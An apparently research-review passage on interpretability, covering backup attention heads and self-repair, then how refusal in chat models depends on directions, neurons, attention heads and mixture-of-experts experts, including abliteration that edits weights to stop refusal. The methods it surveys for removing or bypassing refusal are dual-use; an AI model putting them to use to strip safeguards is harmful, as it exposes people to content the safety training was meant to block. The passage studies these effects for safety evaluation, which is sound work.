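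Another measurement could also detect the backups, without any ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers scored 0.93. But this shows only that heads are active together. When the researchers removed the top eight heads from each ranking along with the name movers, the heads from conditional co-ablation more closely reproduced the effect of removing the known backups.

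The experiment also shows how strongly the two groups compensate for each other. The correct name's lead was 2.57 logits in the intact model. Removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30. Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 1.27 − 2.29 − 2.27 + 2.57 = −0.72. Even with all eleven heads removed, the model still preferred the correct name in 71% of cases, so it must have other ways to do the task.

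### Beyond one circuit in one model

GPT-2 small is the only model with a documented list of backup heads, so tests on other models have to be less direct. For these tests, the researchers used induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences. In eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads.

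That comparison shows that the chosen heads matter, but not that they were hidden. In three of the eight models, ablating the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than ablating the chosen ones. One of the gradient-based methods that had done poorly on the Mary-and-John task did about as well here, on average, as conditional co-ablation. Many induction heads are active at once in the intact model, so there may be few dormant backups to find.

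The researchers also used the method to choose which heads to prune in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Scoring every head only once may lead to pruning a head and its backup together, because each looks dispensable while the other is present. Recalculating the scores after every removal avoids this. After the researchers removed half of GPT-2 small's heads, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 81 with recalculated scores, 113 with fixed scores and 201 with the best competing method. The method outperformed its competitors on all four models, though most of the advantage came from how it scores heads rather than from the recalculation.

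### Too many combinations, too much damage

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of any size. Conditional co-ablation needed only 283 ablation runs per prompt for that model. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B, it took about six minutes on one graphics processor with 48 prompts. The method needs so few runs because it tests each candidate against only one combination, the primary set. It can therefore miss a backup that stays inactive until a component outside that set is also removed.

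Another way to narrow the search is to use the weights to infer which heads communicate. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads into communities this way, then removed a whole community involved in induction. The removal destroyed far more of the model's induction ability than the effects of the community's parts would suggest.

Removing many components together can also wreck the model. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing six random layers from the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B multiplied its perplexity by about 640,000. A model this damaged would lose any behaviour, whether or not the behaviour depended on those six layers.

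A search for backups can do more damage to the target task without being a better search. On the Mary-and-John task, removing the name movers and the known backups reduced accuracy to 71%. Removing the name movers and eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method reduced it to 18%, but none of those eight heads was a known backup, and removing them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much.

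### Multi-lesion methods in neuroscience and genetics

Neuroscientists have for about two decades used Shapley values to analyse combinations of lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested the approach on a small network that had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. One neuron seemed almost irrelevant when they silenced it alone, yet it had the highest Shapley value. Cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, even though silencing the whole neuron, which also removed this connection, did little. Silencing the neuron may have done little because it also blocked a harmful input to it. If so, a single lesion can hide a component's importance even when there is no backup, because it removes a benefit and a harm together.

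Experimenters rarely have results for every combination, so they often train a statistical model to predict the missing ones. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, had data on 21 of the 32 possible combinations of five yeast DNA-repair genes, and on 31 of the 256 for eight pairs of neurons that guide worms towards chemicals. When they predicted each yeast result from the others, their model explained about 80% of the variance. A model can do well on average and still miss a rare combination that causes sudden failure. If any one of three components is enough and every measured combination leaves at least one intact, experimenters can't tell from the data what happens when all three are removed.

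Stroke researchers cannot even choose which regions are damaged. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, 2024) combined the real lesions of 581 patients with invented brain functions that depended on one or two regions, including pairs in which either region could support the function. It then tested which analysis methods recovered the right regions. Methods that analysed all the damaged regions together were considerably more accurate than those that analysed one region at a time. The comparison somewhat favoured the multi-region methods, because the researchers trained them in two or three ways and kept the most accurate result. Some earlier comparisons had found no clear advantage.

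Researchers can choose which parts of a language model to ablate, undo each ablation and repeat it on the same prompts. They can therefore test suspected backups directly instead of inferring them from whatever damage is available.

### Consequences for safety claims

None of these experiments tests refusal, but they limit what anyone can conclude from experiments that do. If refusal survives the removal of one head, that head may be irrelevant, or it may normally contribute to refusal while another head can take its place. To show that the head is irrelevant, researchers also need to ablate it together with other heads and compare the results with random ablations of equal size.

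A list of the components behind a behaviour has the same weakness if researchers made it by testing components one at a time. A developer who monitors only the listed components could miss a backup's activity. Disabling those components to remove a dangerous ability could also leave the ability largely intact, just as GPT-2 small lost only about a tenth of the correct name's lead without its three name movers. Conditional co-ablation can help check such a list, but only after researchers have identified the components that the intact model normally uses.

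## How concentrated is refusal inside a model?

Researchers who ablate refusal disagree widely about how much of a model it depends on. Some have removed it by deleting one direction from the residual stream or disturbing one attention head, while others have deleted 20 heads and seen almost no change.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues raised this question in a study of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's residual stream over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. For example, averages of (5, 2) and (1, 2) differ only in the first number, so subtracting them gives (4, 0). They calculated many such differences for each model and kept the one that affected refusal most and everything else least.

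Before the ablation, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them comply with many of these requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B answered a question about how yoga benefits physical health by saying that the information could be dangerous. So the models needed this direction to refuse, and adding it was enough to cause a refusal. A single direction is a very small part of the residual stream, which has 1,536 dimensions in a more recent model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 5,120 in the 14B version.

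The default system prompt made a large difference in the bigger Llama-2 models, as it did in Llama-2 7B. With the prompt, refusal largely survived removal of the direction, and harmful compliance was 6.9% in the 13B model and 4.4% in the 70B. Without the prompt, removing the direction left compliance at 61.0% and 62.9%.

### From a direction to a cone

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the refusal direction was unique. Instead of averaging, they used optimisation to search for directions that controlled refusal but had little effect on harmless conversations. Removing these directions had smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one lowered it to 56.7. The averaged direction apparently carries some information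 largely unrelated to refusal.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Take several vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, all at right angles to each other. The cone they span contains every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (3, 4) but not (1, −1), because a negative amount of b₂ would push against refusal.

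To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. But as they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had only weak effects. This happened more slowly in the larger Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because a wider residual stream has more room for separate directions.

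### Why orthogonal directions can affect each other

Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so that their dot product is zero. Removing one of them from the stream leaves the amount of the other unchanged at that point in the network. If r·v = 0, then

r·(h − (h·v)v) = r·h.

Later layers can make the amount along one direction depend on the amount along another, even if the two directions are orthogonal. Suppose the residual stream contains 4 units along v and 1 unit along an orthogonal direction r, and a later neuron adds half the amount along v to the amount along r. In the intact model, the amount along r rises to 1 + 2 = 3. If an experimenter removes v first, the neuron adds nothing and the amount along r stays at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of influence in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other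 in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the residual stream unchanged at every layer. By adding this requirement to their search, they found several directions that barely affected each other. Removing any one of them made the model comply with harmful requests much more often than removing a random direction did, though those found later had weaker effects.

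In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of the independent directions together raised compliance further, and removing four raised it more than removing the averaged direction alone. Removing several averaged directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of the refusal mechanism, while the averaged ones mostly capture the same part.

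Representational independence is limited. The search enforced it only at the last token of the prompt, and it concerns how strongly each direction is present, not how later layers use that direction. Two directions could be independent in this sense and still feed into a single decision.

### Different reasons for refusing

Refusals for different reasons could also depend on different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to incomplete questions, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. In Gemma-2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly orthogonal.

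Adding any of the 11 directions had a similar effect on how often the models refused, and also made them refuse harmless requests more often. The directions differed mainly in how they changed the wording of the responses. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced responses stressing that the model was not human, while a direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

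Joad and colleagues also removed each direction and counted how many of the models' earlier refusals disappeared. Removing the main safety direction stopped 12.5% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 14.1% in Llama-3 8B and 1.8% in Gemma-2 9B. These low figures are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' results for the first two models, or with the collapse of safety refusals that Joad and colleagues themselves report after removing a safety direction.

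Removing a single direction, calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds, stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. So most refusals in these models had something in common that one ablation could remove.

A further analysis broke the stream down into thousands of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. The different kinds of refusal shared a small core of these features, but each also had some of its own, such as one linked to legal disclaimers.

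### Three claims about multiple directions

Coalson and Hong doubt that the extra directions protect refusal. They removed one direction from each of four ordinary models, and harmful compliance rose sharply in all four. They conclude that whatever redundancy the other directions provide is "not functional". Wollschläger and colleagues, by contrast, emphasise that several mechanisms drive refusal. Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate three claims:

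- Several directions can induce refusal when an experimenter adds them.
- Several directions are active when the model refuses by itself.
- Refusal survives the loss of any one direction.

A hypothetical model refuses whenever its signals along two directions add up to at least 6. A harmful request produces a signal of 4 along each, for a total of 8, so the model refuses. Removing either direction leaves 4, and the model complies. A harmless request produces no signal, but adding 6 along either direction makes the model refuse. Either direction can therefore induce refusal, and both are active on the harmful request, yet refusal does not survive the loss of either one. With a threshold of 4, it would.

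The experiments strongly support the claim that several directions can induce refusal. There is also good evidence that several are active, because removing any of Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions raised compliance, and removing an inactive direction would have changed nothing. But the same result counts against the idea that refusal survives the removal of a single direction, because compliance would not have risen if the remaining directions had fully compensated for the missing one.

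Refusal survives ablation in some models. Llama-2 13B and 70B kept most of their refusals when they had their system prompt, and Winninger's Qwen3 14B kept most of its refusals after losing five directions. These models may have backup mechanisms for refusal, or the experimenters may have removed the wrong directions. Coalson and Hong's specially trained Llama-3 8B is a clearer case, because it still refused after losing directions that could each induce refusal.

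### Recognising harm and refusing

A model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's request with the residual stream at the last token of the full prompt, which includes fixed markers after the request. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, activations clustered by whether the model went on to refuse or comply.

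They derived a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them. They followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which the researchers took as evidence that the model's judgement had not changed.

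The evidence from the refusal direction is ambiguous because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, so the direction might have produced that word regardless of what the model judged. A reader raised a related objection when the researchers described the work on the forum LessWrong. The researchers accepted that the direction may act shallowly, by producing the words of a refusal. The change to "Certainly" does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the two directions do different things.

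Zhao and colleagues ran these tests on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, according to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026). *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) extends the comparison to 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The base models already carried information about harm, especially in what early attention layers added to the residual stream. In the chat models, feed-forward blocks produced most of the signal that led to refusal. Disturbing attention changed that signal, but much less when the researchers kept the outputs of later feed-forward blocks unchanged. Attention therefore seems to influence refusal largely through the feed-forward blocks.

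*HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1 8B and that the overall structure is similar in five model families.

Recognising harm normally leads a model to refuse, but not if the link between recognition and refusal is missing. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) strengthened the recognition of harm in Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. This changed how the models interpreted ambiguous requests, and more than 93% of those changes ended in refusal. With the parts that carry out refusal disabled, even a very strong recognition signal did not make the models refuse.

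Fine-tuning can apparently break the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Zhao and colleagues found that when models were trained to accept harmful requests, their internal representations of how harmful those requests were changed little. Safety training would therefore appear to have survived in a test of recognition but collapsed in a test of refusal.

### From 50 neurons to 20,000

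Estimates of how many neurons refusal depends on differ by a factor of several hundred. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment that also appears in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. They compared models before and after safety training and identified the neurons whose activity differed most. As the earlier model wrote its reply, they replaced the activity of 20,000 of its neurons with that of the same neurons in the safety-trained model.

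In a transplant experiment, 20,000 neurons reproduced more than 90% of the trained model's safety score, while random sets of the same size had no effect. These neurons made up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2 7B, 4.4% in Mistral 7B and 2.9% in Gemma 7B. They were therefore enough to provide most of the benefit of safety training. The experiment deleted nothing, so it doesn't show that a model would stop refusing without them.

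The effect of deleting all the safety neurons would be hard to interpret anyway, since many of them also affect helpfulness. About 15,000 were also in a set that Chen and colleagues found by training models to be helpful. When they replaced the activations of these shared neurons in the safety-trained model with those from the helpfulness-trained model, the safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe.

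Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, removed 50 of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B, or 0.014%. They then measured how much higher the model scored words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", than words that open an answer, such as "Sure". On 200 harmful requests not used to choose the neurons, this gap shrank by 57%. Removing 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%.

The deletion changed the form of the reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model complied with only three, each time with a disclaimer. In 57% of cases, it replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control how the model refuses but have little influence on whether it does. The warnings continued even after they deleted 500 neurons.

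A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict this. The intact model refused 14 requests, but after the same 50 neurons were ablated, its replies to 12 of them were scored as compliance. The scoring may explain the difference. The smaller test distinguished only refusal from compliance and used 60-token replies, so it could have counted a warning as compliance. The larger test is the better guide because it had a separate category for warnings.

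The effect also depended on the model. In Llama-3.2 3B, deleting 50 neurons turned 5 of 12 refusals into compliance, while in Gemma-2 9B no deletion changed the preference for refusal words.

In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) suppressed refusal in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters by overriding one neuron in each. Overriding a neuron is a different test from deleting it, because an overridden neuron can add a misleading signal of its own.

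### One attention head or more than 20

The results for attention heads differ even more. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, raised the harmful compliance rate of Llama-2 7B chat from 4% to 64% by disturbing one head, which contains 0.006% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna 7B, built on the same base model, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. They chose the head separately for each request, but disturbing a single fixed head in Llama-2 raised the rate almost as much.

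Their method made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it passed on an average of the text instead of the parts it would normally select. When they instead silenced the output of the same heads for every request, compliance in Llama-2 rose by at most three percentage points, even with five heads silenced. When they chose the heads separately for each request, silencing raised compliance by an average of 22 points on one set of requests and 30 on another. The two methods' lists of the ten most important heads hardly overlapped.

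Zhou and colleagues infer that these heads matter because they extract information about harm. Alternatively, a head that passes on the wrong information may do more damage than one that passes on none, and the experiment would then exaggerate how much the intact model depends on it. Zhou and colleagues also put the base model's attention weights into the chat model, which still refused almost as well as before, consistent with the finding that base models already carry information about harm.

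Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, removed up to 20 attention heads ranked as important (2% to 3% of all heads) from each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters. At most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each model changed.

Larger deletions can have a clear effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that Llama-3 began to give detailed harmful answers after losing 50 heads. After a Qwen model lost 200 heads, 46% of its replies were vague or noncommittal, and many began with an apology for not understanding the request. A phrase-matching judge would count those apologies as refusals.

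### Many writers can share one bottleneck

Refusal can seem concentrated when researchers remove a direction and spread out when they remove attention heads, and both results can be true of the same model. Suppose 20 heads each write 5% of a refusal signal along one direction. Removing one head leaves 95% of the signal, and removing five leaves 75%. Removing the direction leaves none of it, because that deletes what all 20 heads wrote.

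Whether the model still refuses depends on how much of the signal refusal requires. If it requires 60%, the model will still refuse after losing eight heads but will comply after losing nine. Refusal could therefore survive a small deletion and fail after a larger one even if the model had no backups.

Refusal would survive the loss of more attention heads if the model had backup heads. But if the backups wrote along the same direction as the original heads, directional ablation would delete their output too. The self-repair found in earlier experiments is therefore compatible with refusal collapsing when one direction is removed.

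One head can still matter a great deal if many others depend on it. Suppose 16 of the 20 heads that write along the refusal direction rely on an early head for the information that a request is harmful. Disrupting that early head would leave only 20% of the signal, from the other four. Its direct effect on refusal might be zero, because it writes nothing along the refusal direction itself, but its total effect would be large. The head that mattered most in Zhou and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2 is in one of the earliest layers, which is consistent with this explanation.

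The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B may come after the bottleneck. They are all in the last fifth of the network, where they could turn a decision to refuse into particular words. That would explain why Liu and colleagues found that deleting them changed the wording but left the decision mostly intact.

When Wollschläger and colleagues removed independent directions from Gemma 2 2B, each removal weakened refusal further, which suggests that the bottleneck can be wider than one dimension, with the signal passing along several directions at once. These few directions are still a small target compared with the hundreds of attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons that can write to them.

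This account fits the main results, but it combines evidence from different models, prompts and judges. A direct test would measure, in one model, how much each component writes along the refusal directions. It would then remove the components and the directions in turn, using the same requests and judge.

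## Does a model's architecture change what survives?

Many components can write a refusal signal, but the signal still has to reach the output. A model's architecture determines which routes the signal can take and which later components can respond when an earlier one is missing. Training determines how the model uses those routes. The two influences are hard to separate because researchers usually compare finished models that differ in both.

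### Residual connections

Residual connections let each layer add to the residual stream, so if an experimenter skips a layer, the next one still receives everything the earlier layers added.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, showed that architecture strongly affects whether an image classifier still works after losing a layer. Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block from a 110-layer network with residual connections usually made no noticeable difference, although the network had not been trained to tolerate missing blocks.

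They explained the difference by counting paths. With two layers, the output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)),

so information can pass through both layers, either one, or neither. That makes four paths. A network with n layers has 2ⁿ, and deleting a layer leaves half of them. Without residual connections there is only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

However, the number of paths left is a poor guide to how much ability remains. Deleting 10 of the residual network's 54 blocks left one in 1,024 of its paths, but the error rate was only around 20%, so most of the paths evidently mattered little.

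*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that deleting any single layer except the first hardly affected a transformer language model's predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) attributes the redundancy between layers to the architecture rather than to a fault in training.

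When a layer is removed, the residual connection preserves what the other layers wrote. A model can therefore tolerate a missing layer without having a backup for it, but any behaviour that depended on that layer's contribution would still be lost.

### Parallel and sequential blocks

In most transformers, attention writes to the stream first and the feed-forward block then reads the result. Pythia models use a parallel arrangement, which *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) contrasts with the sequential blocks of Qwen. Both parts of a parallel block read the same stream:

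x_next = x + attention(x) + MLP(x).

Both formulas leave out normalisation. A feed-forward block in this arrangement cannot respond to the loss of an attention head in its own layer. In the last layer of a Pythia model, only the final normalisation comes after the heads, so Rushing and Nanda could attribute any self-repair there to normalisation alone. In a sequential model such as Llama-7B, a feed-forward block follows the heads in the last layer and can respond to the loss of one.

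In a deep network, this difference removes only a small part of the possible compensation. However, *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that Pythia-6.9B tolerated changes to its layers, especially to their order, less well than Mistral-7B and Llama-2 7B. Parallel blocks might contribute to that, but the models also differ in their training.

### The placement of normalisation

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, set out the two main places to put normalisation. If F is an attention or feed-forward block and LN is the normalisation, the original transformer used post-norm:

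x_next = LN(x + F(x)).

Most current language models use pre-norm, which normalises what the block reads and leaves the stream alone:

x_next = x + F(LN(x)).

A simplified pre-norm model shows why architecture could affect whether a behaviour survives ablation. Suppose every block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the residual stream. After four additions the stream has length √4 = 2, so the fourth block's output is half as long as the stream. After a hundred additions the length is 10 and the hundredth block's output is only a tenth as long, so removing a late block changes the stream proportionally much less than removing an early one.

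In a post-norm model, normalisation returns the stream to length 1 after every addition. The newest output always has the same relative size, and each normalisation shrinks everything older by a factor of √2. After ten more additions, an early output has 1/32 of its original length unless later blocks renew it. Chen and Wei derive the same rate of shrinkage for the error signals that pass backwards through the network during training, and they use this to explain why deep post-norm models are hard to train.

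Experiments broadly agree with this picture of pre-norm models. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes their early blocks as critical and their deeper ones as nearly redundant. It proposes a design with several residual streams, in which the damage from removing a block varies less with depth. *SiameseNorm* (2026) introduces a design that periodically normalises its main stream. Removing a single layer from that model raised prediction error more than removing one from a pre-norm baseline.

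Both papers present these results as improvements because more of the layers contribute usefully to the output. The same change makes a model less robust, since fewer of its layers can be removed without harm. Neither paper measures refusal, but if refusal survives the removal of a late layer from a pre-norm model, that may be because the layer was contributing little.

### Hybrid models

Attention gives a model direct access to every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear-attention and state-space layers reduce this by keeping a fixed-size summary and updating it token by token. Hybrid models combine attention with one of these mechanisms, so information can move between tokens in two ways.

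*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* tests two models that combine full attention with a second mechanism, to see whether either mechanism works without the other. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 linear-attention layers and 6 full-attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has a state-space path and an attention path side by side in each of its 36 blocks. Both are base models without safety fine-tuning, so the results concern general ability and not refusal.

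The main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If p is the probability the model gives to each correct token, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Model | Part removed | Perplexity | Increase | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
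| Qwen3.5-0.8B | None | 7.6 | | 48.9% |
| | 18 linear-attention layers | 268,337 | 35,200 times | 25.0% |
| | 6 attention layers | 625 | 82 times | 21.4% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | None | 5.6 | | 56.8% |
| | State-space path, all blocks | 295 | 53 times | 22.4% |
| | Attention path, all blocks | 17.7 | 3.2 times | 22.8% |

The Qwen3.5 comparison is uneven because removing linear attention meant skipping three times as many layers as removing attention, and skipping a layer also removed its feed-forward block. The Falcon comparison is fairer because it removed one path from every block and kept the feed-forward parts. There too, the state-space path mattered more for predicting text. On MMLU, though, every removal lowered the score to about the 25% expected from guessing, so neither mechanism could replace the other.

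The researchers also removed six random layers from Qwen3.5, which gave an average perplexity of 41,154, 66 times the figure for removing the six attention layers. They take this as a sign that removing one type of component can do less damage than removing arbitrary layers, but they urge caution because the random results varied so much.

The 66-fold difference comes from one of the five trials, which happened to remove layer 0, the first layer, and produced a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is lower than the 625 for removing attention. Layer 0 uses linear attention, so removing attention left it in place, and a fair control would have done the same.

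Averages of a few random removals are unreliable in other models too. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7 across three random removals of layers from Mistral.

The study's control was Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ordinary transformer whose perplexity rose about 640,000-fold when it lost six random layers. The average increase for Qwen3.5, a hybrid, was about 5,400-fold. The researchers suggest that a hybrid's remaining type of layer may partly compensate for the missing one, but they did not test this. The hybrid's average again comes almost entirely from the trial without layer 0, and the two models belong to different generations of Qwen. The researchers also warn against comparing the size of the damage across designs, because skipping a whole Qwen layer is a different operation from silencing one path in a Falcon block.

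### Refusal without attention

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether refusal directions depend on attention. They recorded two models' activation vectors on the same prompts and found a rotation that aligned one set with the other. Because a rotation cannot stretch or reshape a set of vectors, a good match suggests that the two models represent harm similarly.

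They then rotated a refusal direction from Llama-3.1 8B into Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model with no attention. Removing the rotated direction raised harmful compliance from 10.5% to 44.0%, about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction did. With a random direction removed instead, compliance was 9.0%. The evidence was weaker in RWKV-6, a recurrent model. Removing the rotated direction raised compliance from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised it, to 32.3%.

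In the hybrid model Zamba2 7B, the effect of ablation can depend on which path is edited. Removing the direction from the outputs of the state-space layers raised compliance from 8.9% to 93.3%, compared with 22.8% for a random direction. Removing it from the attention outputs raised compliance only to 16.7%, too small a change to be conclusive. Someone who edited only the attention path might have concluded that refusal was robust in this model. Zamba2 has state-space layers throughout but attention only at intervals, so the difference may partly reflect how many places each edit changed.

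Architecture therefore does not seem to decide whether a model has a refusal direction, but it can affect which components write the signal.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for every token and runs only the few with the highest scores. The block's output is the weighted sum

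Σ pₑ · expertₑ(x)

over the selected experts, where pₑ is the weight the router gives to expert e. This design could spread refusal over many experts, or concentrate it in the few that process harmful requests.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) looked for the refusal signal in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. First they calculated a refusal direction from the whole residual stream at one layer and token position. Subtracting it produced harmful compliance rates of 66% to 94%, depending on the model and system prompt. Then they calculated directions from the output of a single expert.

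Compliance averaged 78% of the rate for the whole stream when the expert's layer and token position could be chosen freely, and 54% when the expert had to come from the location that had worked best for the whole stream. The best place to find the signal in a layer's total output is evidently not always the best place to find it in an expert.

These percentages overstate what one expert contributes, because they do not subtract the intact models' compliance. Without a system prompt, OLMoE already complied with 64% of the harmful requests, and the whole-stream direction raised this to 90%. An intervention that did nothing would therefore have scored 71% on this measure. Subtracting the starting rates lowers the two averages to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, the single expert at the fixed location did not raise compliance.

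Before any such correction, using all the selected experts at the fixed location recovered 61% of the signal. The rest must have come from attention or from earlier layers, whose outputs remain in the stream and bypass the experts. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt lowered the share recovered at fixed locations from 76% to less than half, although lower starting rates explain part of that drop. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries the refusals prompted by such instructions, but they did not test attention separately.

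This method subtracts a signal but leaves every expert in place. It can therefore show that an expert's output contains a usable refusal signal, but not whether refusal would survive if that expert were removed.

### Are there safety experts?

Several earlier studies identified "safety experts" by finding the experts that routers choose more often for harmful prompts. Marbut and colleagues found a few such experts in GPT-OSS when they counted only the highest-scoring expert for each token. But GPT-OSS runs four experts per token, and the highest-scoring one has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When they counted all four, most of the apparent concentration in a few experts disappeared. GPT-OSS was the only model they tested in which directions from these experts suppressed refusal significantly better than directions from randomly chosen ones.

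In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) removed experts to make models faster, keeping about two thirds of those the router would normally run for each token. They then sent nine models harmful requests inside a prompt that told the model not to refuse.

Compliance rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Human raters found a smaller increase of 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE. The other six models showed no significant increase, and two of them, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B, became safer.

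How a model weights its remaining experts may help explain the difference. Some models rescale these weights so that they always add up to the same total. In the others, removing experts also weakens the block's combined output. All three models that became less safe lack this rescaling, but so do two of the six that did not become less safe.

The timing of the removal had a clearer effect. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then ran fewer, nearly all the extra compliance disappeared. Refusal in these models seems to depend on having all the usual experts mainly at the start of the reply.

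Routers also give safety training a shortcut that ordinary transformers lack. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, worked with OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B. They found that fine-tuning could make a model safer by sending harmful requests to experts that already handled them safely, without correcting the others. When they restored the original routing, the improvement collapsed. Refusal learned in this way could survive damage to many of the experts and still fail after a change to the router. (Developers can also train an expert specifically so that they can remove it later, but ordinary training does not produce such a clean separation.)

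### Older and newer releases

If newer models resist the removal of refusal better than older ones, their designs may have become more robust. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares an older and a newer release in five pairs, two from the Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Abliteration is a common name for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer models kept anywhere from 1 percentage point less refusal than their predecessors to 37 points more.

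Much of this variation had little to do with resistance to the edits. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused 13 to 16 points more before any edit, and the gap was about the same afterwards. Gemma's increase came entirely from a set of malicious-code prompts that Young compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma kept less refusal than the older one.

OLMo is the strongest case of greater resistance. Its two releases refused almost equally often before the edits, but afterwards the newer one refused 37 points more often. This was the only increase that exceeded both of Young's estimates of the variation between repeated runs. The newer model's resistance did not extend to a different type of edit, which does not rely on a refusal direction and left similarly little refusal in both models.

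Young's comparison cannot show whether architecture was responsible. The newer Qwen models mix linear attention with full attention, but they also had different safety training from their predecessors. Across the pairs, the releases differ in size, depth, attention pattern and the ability to process images. Each family has only one or two steps from an older model to a newer one, too few to separate the effects of these changes. If the newer Qwen models keep more refusal, linear attention and better safety training explain the result equally well.

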